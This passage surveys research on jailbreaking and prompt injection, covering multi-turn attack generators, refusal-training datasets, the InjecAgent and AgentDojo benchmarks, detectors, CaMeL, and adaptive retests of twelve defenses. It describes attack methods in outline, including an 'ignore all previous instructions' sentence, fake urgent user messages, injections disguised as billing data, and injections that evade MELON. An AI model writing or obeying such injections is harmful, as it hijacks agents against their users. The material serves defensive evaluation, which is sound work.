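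*M2S* (2025) rewrote human multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts and found that they remained effective, often more so than the original conversations. Much of their strength must therefore lie in what the people wrote. Context may still matter, since each single prompt contains the material that the conversation had built up, but an attacker may be able to supply it all at once.

The number of turns can affect whether an attack succeeds, even when nobody writes the prompts by hand. Ingebretsen, a coauthor of *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), describes tests of one attack in single-turn and multi-turn versions. Models and guardrails that resisted either version did not necessarily resist the other, so a benchmark with only the single-turn version would misjudge some of them.

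Automated attackers can also succeed very often over several turns. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used several language models to imitate a human red team. One plans a set of personas and storylines, another writes each message, and a third scores the target's answers from 1 to 5. If the score drops, a fourth rewrites the message. On HarmBench, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3 percent of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 39 percent for PAIR and 12.5 percent for GCG.

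Attacks with more turns did not always succeed more often, though, so the method of attack evidently matters as well as the number of messages. CodeAttack, which hides a request in a single-turn programming task, had a 70.5 percent success rate on GPT-4o. Crescendo, which gradually leads a harmless conversation toward the harmful request, reached 46 percent.

### Training on conversations

Once programs could generate multi-turn attacks, developers could also train models on them. The ActorAttack team, whose method builds conversations around people and things related to the harmful topic, made an early training set called SafeMTData. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to make XGuard-Train, which is about 20 times larger, with 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests. Where a jailbreak had succeeded, they replaced the harmful answers with refusals.

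They then trained the same two models on ordinary data, either alone or with part of one of these sets added. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B show which attacks each set helped defend against.

| Training data | X-Teaming success | ActorAttack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| With SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| With XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each training set gave the best protection against the program that had produced it. SafeMTData more than halved ActorAttack's success rate but barely affected X-Teaming's. XGuard-Train nearly halved X-Teaming's rate but reduced ActorAttack's only slightly. Both programs produce multi-turn attacks, so the label "multi-turn" would also hide this difference. Rahman and colleagues think that SafeMTData overfits to ActorAttack. By the same reasoning, some of XGuard-Train's advantage against X-Teaming probably comes from overfitting.

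Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar pattern, with more transfer from XGuard-Train. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 44 percent to 8.9 percent with SafeMTData and to 18.9 percent with XGuard-Train. The X-Teaming results are harder to interpret because Rahman and colleagues give two figures for each conversation-trained model, apparently from a smaller and a larger search. X-Teaming succeeded less often with XGuard-Train than with SafeMTData in both cases. Its success rates were 22.6 percent and 49.1 percent in one, and 52.2 percent and 93.7 percent in the other.

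Training models to refuse in conversations of several turns did little for single-turn safety. WildGuard's adversarial prompts succeeded against Llama 25.8 percent of the time after training on ordinary data, 27.3 percent with SafeMTData and 23.7 percent with XGuard-Train. Training on SafeMTData also cut Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 70 to 33 percent, while XGuard-Train cut it to 63 percent.

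The order of events suggests that earlier defenses neglected conversations because they were harder to automate. Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, which may be why most earlier work on defenses used only automated ones. They also had to leave out Crescendo because its code was not yet public. Training sets followed when programs made conversations cheap to produce, and the same teams built both. No benchmark had to add a multi-turn category first. HarmBench did help, since Li and colleagues used its requests to test attacks missing from its own list, as did Rahman and colleagues.

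New attack generators need less and less human input. *SEMA*, from 2026, trains an attacking model with reinforcement learning, without existing strategies or outside data. Defenders can use this method to produce more varied training conversations, but attackers can use it too.

### Several turns or simply more tries

A conversation gives an attacker several chances to get a harmful answer. X-Teaming, for example, counts a success as soon as any reply gets the top score, so its high success rate might come more from repeated attempts than from the conversation itself. If so, developers would do better to limit attempts than to train on long dialogues.

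Rahman and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when they had more chances. They attacked a Llama model trained on SafeMTData, without using the step that rewrites failed messages. In conversations of up to seven turns, the success rate rose from 70.7 percent with 10 plans to 97.6 percent with 40. With 10 plans, it rose from 19.5 percent at two turns to 92.7 percent at eight. The percentages are all multiples of 1/41, so the test set was probably very small. More turns also give an attacker both more context and more replies that could count as a success, so this test can't separate the two effects.

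Repeating a request can work without a conversation. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2 and found no successes when they sampled one response to each. When they sampled 100 responses per request, a judge found at least one success for 50 percent of the requests. Judge errors also accumulate over that many responses. A judge that wrongly flagged one response in 200 would give a score of 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent, to a model that never gave a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues' informal check by hand gave 42 percent, so judge error probably doesn't explain all the successes.

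They saw a similar effect with role-play. A science-fiction template worked on 32 percent of requests to Vicuna with one response per request, and on 66 percent with five. If every request had the same 32 percent chance each time, five responses would have given 85 percent. The observed 66 percent suggests that repetition helps much more with some requests than with others.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under equal limits. Originally, the attacks could send up to 50 messages, and each used its own judge. The limited version allowed ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the scores, requiring all three judges to agree. These are the results for GPT-5 on 159 HarmBench behaviors.

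| Attack | Original budget and judge | Limited budget | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo until both were tested with the same limits and judges. The measured success rate of Foot-in-the-Door, in which the attacker asks for slightly more with each message, fell under these conditions, almost entirely because of the change in judges. Multi-turn attacks often get partial answers, and a lenient judge counts these as successes.

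The ranking under equal conditions also suggests that a conversation is more effective when the attack writes each message after reading the target's last reply. Crescendo and X-Teaming work this way and did best, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's, its success rate dropped substantially. They also found that repeating Crescendo's single strategy with some randomness eventually did about as well as working through X-Teaming's list of strategies.

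None of these comparisons gives a single-turn attack as many tries as a conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer by allowing one attempt at each. Its conversations succeeded more often than automatically generated single-turn prompts for the same harmful goals. But one attempt at a conversation still involves several messages, and a better single-turn attack might have narrowed the gap.

Retries are also unlikely to explain all of Li and colleagues' results. PAIR retries too, but it succeeded only 5.8 percent of the time against latent adversarial training, compared with 75.4 percent for people. Retries seem to explain much of the difference among multi-turn attacks, but less of the difference between people and the automated attacks of 2024.

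*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides guardrails into those that examine individual words, whole messages or entire sessions. It reports that developers have often tailored guardrails to particular kinds of attack, mainly single-turn ones. A guardrail that checks each message separately can miss an attack spread over several turns. One that follows the whole session could also notice repeated attempts, at least until the attacker opens a new session.

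### Attacks that produce useless answers

Some attacks get past a model's refusals without getting anything useful from it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, noticed this when they tried to reproduce a reported 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The answers were mostly vague or incoherent and, in full, they contained no usable instructions.

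Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests with answers that a judge can check. The judge gives each response two ratings from 1 to 5, for how specific and how convincing it is, and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An incoherent answer with the lowest rating on both scales scores 0, the same as a refusal.

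Souly and colleagues compared this judge and several others with human ratings of 1,361 responses. The old method of searching for refusal phrases overrated responses by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it ranked attacks partly in the opposite order to the human raters. HarmBench's judge overrated responses by only 0.01, about the same as StrongREJECT's. Empty answers are therefore a larger problem for studies that search for phrases than for HarmBench's own scores.

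Souly and colleagues also investigated whether jailbreaks make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so worse answers had to come from reduced ability. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They noticed this loss of ability especially with unusual encodings.

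Nguyen and colleagues show how this could mislead someone choosing what to defend against. They tested eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B, and scored the responses both by searching for refusal phrases and by having another Qwen3 model apply StrongREJECT's criteria. The table gives the average success rate over the three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase found | StrongREJECT's criteria |
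|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 22.7% |
| Science-fiction role-play | 66.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 14.0% | 15.3% |

A developer who used refusal phrases to measure whether attacks succeeded would defend against translation first and persuasion almost last, although persuasion was the most effective attack by the stricter measure. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The evidence that persuasion was the most effective attack is weaker than the evidence that translation failed, because the same Qwen3 model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the answers, and because the attacks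 had different numbers of tries.

These results come from small models, so dismissing a whole family of attacks because of them would be risky. *Speak Easy* (2025) found that exchanges with several steps and languages easily produced answers that were both informative and practical. Translation can therefore be part of a harmful attack even if a simple translated request fails. Encodings may also degrade stronger models' answers less, just as GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions that GPT-3.5 could not read. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested mostly ciphers and reached the conclusion in its title.

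## 2024 to 2026: agent benchmarks and defenses against prompt injection

Jailbreak benchmarks score the text a model writes. Prompt injection causes harm through an agent's actions, such as paying the wrong account, so a benchmark for it has to give the agent tools and check how it uses them. Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, do this in different ways.

### How InjecAgent and AgentDojo work

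*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review tells the agent to book an appointment. The agent receives a ready-made tool response containing the instruction, so it doesn't have to find the review itself. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the one the attacker wants. If the goal is to steal data, the agent must also send the data to the attacker.

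Each case has a base version, which contains only the attacker's instruction, and an enhanced version, which adds a fixed sentence before it telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions. The added sentence raised the attack success rate from 24 to 47 percent on a GPT-4 agent but lowered it from 11 to 3 percent on Claude 2. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the sentence alerted Claude 2 to the attack. They also point out that developers can easily filter out a fixed sentence.

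Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments in which the agent has to do the work itself: an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each test case pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker. The injection goes into text that the agent needs to read for the user task and that an outsider could realistically have written. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives

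40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, a short program checks the environment to see whether the agent transferred the money or sent the email. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Programs can also misjudge a run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a travel case in which the program counts an agent as hijacked even though it only quotes hotel reviews word for word.

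AgentDojo reports how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack and during one, and how often it carries out the attacker's task.

The original version had four templates for presenting the attacker's task. Three of them, including InjecAgent's fixed sentence, each succeeded less than 6 percent of the time on GPT-4o. The fourth is written as an important message from the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. It succeeded 48 percent of the time, and picking the best template for each case raised this to 58 percent. The message can be addressed to the model by name and signed with the user's name. Getting either name wrong roughly halved its success rate.

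Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoDojo* that most papers on defenses still use the fixed injections supplied with benchmarks such as AgentDojo. This is some of the clearest evidence that convenience shapes testing, because the ready-made attacks became standard even though AgentDojo's designers had asked for adaptive ones. Researchers still use AgentDojo to test new defenses. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, tests a guardrail on it and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks.

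### Defenses that depend on how an injection reads

Spotlighting marks untrusted text. In the version Debenedetti and colleagues tested, special symbols surround everything a tool returns, and the system prompt includes a rule against obeying instructions between them. The defense relies on the injection staying inside the marks and being recognizable as an instruction. The default message meets both conditions because it neither imitates the symbols nor is disguised as ordinary data. Yet in Ma and colleagues' tests, Spotlighting cut the default attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini only from 59 to 52 percent, and the rate rose slightly on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

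Sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool result. Injections work best at the end of a tool's output, where they succeeded up to 70 percent of the time on GPT-4o, and sandwiching puts the user's request after them. It cut the default attack's success rate from about half to 28 percent. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 69 to 86 percent. The default attack doesn't tell the agent to ignore later instructions, and Debenedetti and colleagues expect sandwiching to fail against an injection that does.

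Other defenses retrain the model. StruQ, from 2024, sends the user's request and the outside data through separate channels and trains the model to follow only the first. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) builds its training examples in four steps:

1. Take a request with some accompanying data.
2. Insert a second, unrelated instruction at a random position in the data to make an attacked prompt x.
3. Record the model's own answer to the original request alone as the preferred answer, y₊.
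4. Record its answer to the inserted instruction as the rejected answer, y₋.

Training then uses direct preference optimization, whose loss for one example is

L = −log σ( β × [ log(p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)) − log(p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y₊ rather than y₋, compared with the original. The injection's random position keeps the model from learning to ignore instructions only at the end of the data. But each injection in the training examples is still a complete instruction for some other task, as in AgentDojo's default attacks. An injection that only changes a fact the user's task depends on, such as an account number, contains no second instruction for the model to ignore.

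Detectors are small classifiers that scan tool outputs for injections. They rely on new injections resembling those in their training data. A detector from ProtectAI cut the default attack's success rate on GPT-4o to 8 percent. But it stopped the agent whenever it flagged anything, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 50 to 21 percent.

### Detectors that learn trigger words

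Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that detectors raised these false alarms partly because the word "ignore" is common in collections of injections, and they had learned to treat it as a sign of an attack. ProtectAI's detector, for example, gave "ignore" extremely high weight in a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, and flagged the question.

To measure the problem, Li and Liu ranked words by how often they occur in harmless text and in injections, and scored each word w by the difference:

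Δr(w) = rank in harmless text − rank in injections

A word's score is its rank in harmless text minus its rank in injections, so a word that ranks 2,000th in harmless text and 20th in injections scores 1,980. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed words that had nothing to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 sentences. A third contain one trigger word, a third contain two, and a third contain three.

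| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard passed only three of the 339 sentences. It also flagged nearly three-quarters of the other harmless text, so trigger words explain only part of its errors. ProtectAI's detector is better evidence for the trigger-word explanation, because it handled other harmless text fairly well and did much worse when trigger words appeared.

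Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, on 20 public collections. They then added injections in 17 formats that the collections seldom covered, such as spreadsheets and log files. This raised the share of injections the detector caught from 70 to 76 percent, but lowered the share of NotInject sentences it let through from 75 to 64 percent. Covering more kinds of injection had strengthened the detector's bias toward trigger words.

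To fix this, Li and Liu first ran the trained detector on each token in its vocabulary. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged must be a learned trigger. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with the new sentences included. The retrained detector produced the InjecGuard scores in the table. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both its test sentences and the new training sentences from the same prompt, so part of the improvement may come from the similar style of the two sets.

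Newer guardrails make far fewer of these errors. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 3.5 percent of those with three. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8 and 10.6 percent. False alarms still rise with the number of trigger words, which suggests that newer guardrails still rely on these words, though less than older ones did.

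### New attacks on the same tasks

A detector that relies on trigger words should also miss injections that avoid them, and a model trained to resist familiar wording may have a similar weakness. In a January 2025 test described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo to test the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without adding a separate defense. That version resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor.

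Red-teamers from the American institute and its British counterpart developed new attacks using a random sample of the Workspace user tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments without being adjusted for them.

The model's good score on the default attacks clearly overstated its security. The experiment is less informative about attack families, because CAISI does not describe the wording of the new attacks, which may have used a new mechanism or been better versions of the "important message" attack. Testing on held-out user tasks shows that an attack carries over to other tasks, but not that the model is weak against unfamiliar families.

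CAISI also added more dangerous goals, such as running a malicious program on the user's computer. Across five injection tasks of varying severity, attacks succeeded an average of 57 percent of the time with one attempt and 80 percent when attackers had 25 attempts. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the increase was too small for every task to have been equally hard.

Ma and colleagues have since automated the search for new injections. Their system, AutoDojo, prompts a language model to study earlier injections and their scores, guess why they failed and write a better one. The model gets six rounds, and its only feedback is how often each attempt succeeded. The table gives results for a GPT-4o-mini agent on 57 user tasks from three of AgentDojo's environments. Progent and ROPE restrict the agent's actions. Progent derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request, and ROPE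 blocks a call if a sensitive detail, such as the payee, came from untrusted text.

| Defense | User tasks completed, no attack | Default attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
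| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(AutoDojo sometimes scores below the default attack because its rules require it to return a new injection, even if an old one works better.)

PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) stopped every default injection, but AutoDojo got past it by writing injections as ordinary data. In one case, the injection was a billing notice with changed payment details and no sentence that read as a command, and the agent paid the attacker. Even with no attack, PIGuard removed harmless sentences that the agent needed. Good results on NotInject evidently do not prevent false alarms on bills and hotel listings.

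AutoDojo beat PIGuard more often when the user stated the task less precisely. It succeeded in 17 percent of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, 31 percent when the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount, and 54 percent when the user left the action itself to a document, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. The last group contains only four user tasks and 6 percent of the test cases, so AgentDojo's average gives little weight to the situation in which PIGuard does worst.

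The default attack is also becoming less useful as a test. It succeeded 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defense, so almost any defense tested on that model would get a near-perfect score.

### Planning before reading

The most effective of the simple defenses in the original AgentDojo tests restricted the agent's tools without examining the injection. Before reading any outside data, the agent chooses the tools that the user's request calls for and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarize emails keeps the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them. This defense cut the default attack's success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5 percent. It doesn't help when the user's task and the attacker's need the same tools, which was true of 17 percent of cases, or when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

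Debenedetti and colleagues suggested a stricter separation for such cases. Debenedetti later led the work on CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison had proposed the basic idea, dividing an agent between two models, in 2023, before AgentDojo. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL as an exception to years of "alarmingly little progress".

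*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: read the chat, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs to extract the address, it passes the chat to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
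3. The interpreter labels that value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the labels.
4. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. A policy might refuse to send a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

An injection in the chat can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. It can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never sees it:

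program = P(user's request, available tools)

The untrusted text does not appear on the right-hand side, so the program is the same whatever that text contains. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a list of attacks, and it covers optimized gibberish, fluent English and methods not yet invented. Erase-and-check's certificate also covered any wording, but only in a suffix of limited length. Untrusted text can still affect the values the program handles and which branch it follows, so CaMeL also needs the labels and policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise explains CaMeL's resilience to unfamiliar injections by its checks on where data came from, which don't depend on matching known strings.

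Garby and colleagues' analysis of AgentDojo's banking cases separates the effects of planning and policies. In 97 of the 144 task pairs, the attacker needs a tool call or file that a program for the user's task would never include. Planning before reading is normally enough to stop these attacks, so two-thirds of the banking cases hardly test the policies. But planning failed twice when they ran CaMeL without its policies on a request to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave control back to the attacker.

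### What CaMeL costs

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, and neither the default attack nor AutoDojo succeeded more than 1.8 percent of the time. With CaMeL, the agents completed 26 to 53 percent of user tasks, compared with 63 to 90 percent without a defense. The average fell from 73 to 37 percent.

Most of this drop in task completion may come from the policies. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, it completed 18 of 48 runs with the policies on and about twice as many with them off. Many ordinary requests require actions that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill to an account number that appears only in the bill. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

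Garby and colleagues built an agent that lets the program explicitly approve a piece of untrusted data. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In Ma and colleagues' tests, ROPE also lost far fewer tasks than CaMeL but let a few attacks succeed. CaMeL's large loss of usefulness therefore comes partly from its particular rules.

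Writing the whole program in advance is harder when each step depends on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found it workable if the planner anticipates what the screen might show. With vague requests, the planner had to prepare for many more possibilities, which raised costs and lowered success. Making five plans instead of one helped considerably. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks a program against security rules before running it and has the planner repair any violation, so the agent does not waste work on a plan that a rule would later block.

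### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

CaMeL does not ensure that the information an agent reads is true. An injection in a hotel listing can make the quarantined model recommend that hotel, and the program will pass on the recommendation as planned. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent were similar. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers place this case outside their threat model. They also treat the user as trusted, so CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks.

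Private information can leak even when the labels work as designed. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and resets it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the reset, and CaMeL leaves the flag labeled as public although it now reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's automatic retries can leak a secret one bit at a time, because whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on the secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes a simplified agent of the same type and finds that an attacker who sees the contents of blocked requests can learn private notes from them, but that showing only which tool the agent tried to use is harmless.

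CaMeL also requires someone to write policies. Ma and colleagues did not test it on AgentDyn because each set of tasks would need its own extensive policies. AgentDyn had earlier reported an attack success rate of zero for CaMeL with every model, but the agents had also completed none of the users' tasks.

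## 2025: twelve defenses retested by attackers who adapt

Unlike CaMeL, most defenses of the time still relied on a model or a filter to tell an attack from ordinary text. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve such defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates when first published. They adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most. The fourteen researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken image-classifier defenses in much the same way years earlier.

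### One search loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the best to guide the next round. GCG and PAIR already fit this description. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing methods to each defense and gave them more resources than the defenses' designers had.

Their gradient attack was GCG, which needs full access to the model's weights. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used GCG against only one defense.

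For the reinforcement learning attack, Nasr and colleagues trained a language model without safety training to attack each defense. They gave it the part of the defense's paper that explains the method. In each session, the model sent an input, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. They ran 32 sessions for each test item and updated the attacking model's weights to favor the inputs that scored higher. The score included the probability that the target model assigned to the attacker's desired output, so the attack required access to the target's probabilities but not its weights.

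The search attack keeps a pool of candidate injections. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some earlier attempts and their results, then writes eight new ones, and another model rates them from 1 to 10. The attack has access to the agent's output and, if the defense is a detector, the detector's confidence score. It can query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

More than 500 human attackers took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired a user task from AgentDojo with an attacker's task. Competitors wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the injection. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus one point per token, so competitors had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

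### The results

The twelve defenses fall into four types. Three use prompting: Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO, which adds a system prompt optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign retrain the model. Four are filters: ProtectAI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard.

The last two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the outside text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarizing task. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from an injection.

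| Type | Defense | Earlier or fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% |
| Retraining | Circuit breakers | 3.8% (average on Llama 3) | 100% |
| Retraining | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Retraining | Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | ProtectAI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 15–28% | 90–94% |
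| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | near 0% | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret | MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

(The filters ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON on Llama 3.3. A dash means no figure given here.)

The rows come from different benchmarks and attackers, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the defenses. The attacker's goal also varies. Circuit breakers failed to prevent harmful answers to HarmBench's requests, while the attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. The reinforcement learning attacker sometimes raised its score without succeeding, for example by repeating a string until the model echoed it, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

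"The Attacker Moves Second" did not test CaMeL or similar designs, which five of the paper's fourteen authors had helped develop. An agent that plans before it reads the injection is certain to resist the attack in most of the paper's scenarios. The paper recommends testing these designs on tasks where the right steps depend on outside data. CaMeL had failed on such tasks when run without its policies.

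### How much the underlying model matters

The 1 percent in the table's first row matches a test of Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's default attack succeeded 28 percent of the time against Spotlighting and 30 percent with no defense. The next table shows the other results for Gemini, with GPT-5 Mini for comparison. The median includes only successful searches.

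| Defense | Default attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Median queries, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
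| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini, the fixed attack already showed that Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor do very little. Only PIGuard and MELON looked perfect against it, so the adaptive test changed the conclusion only for those two. PIGuard still did better than the rest, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it.

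The default attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a fixed test on that model can't distinguish a good defense from a useless one. The search attack can distinguish them, at least roughly. PIGuard and Spotlighting both brought its success rate below 50 percent. ProtectAI's detector appears to have helped the attacker slightly, which suggests that gaps of a few points mean little. Nasr and colleagues also excluded some attacker tasks for that detector. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

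### Better excuses more than new families

The search included ciphers, foreign languages, unusual file formats and fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was new to the published literature. Many of the successful injections they print are still direct instructions to send an email, as AgentDojo's default attack might be, but with a more believable reason. Against sandwiching, the attacker presented the malicious task as a step the user's own request required, so repeating the request did not help. Against StruQ, the attacker imitated system messages. Against MELON, an attacker who knew how the defense works wrote injections that applied only when the agent was not summarizing.

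The retest is strong evidence that the published scores were misleading, but much weaker evidence that defenses fail outside the attack families in benchmarks. The attackers always changed how much effort they spent, and they also changed the wording and sometimes the attack family. Nobody measured the effects of these changes separately. Some of the failures involved attack families the defense was supposed to handle. For the prompting defenses, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defense and those that worked without it.

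### People against the search program

On 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison overstates the gap because the human figure pools everyone who attempted a scenario, which could be hundreds of people, while the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

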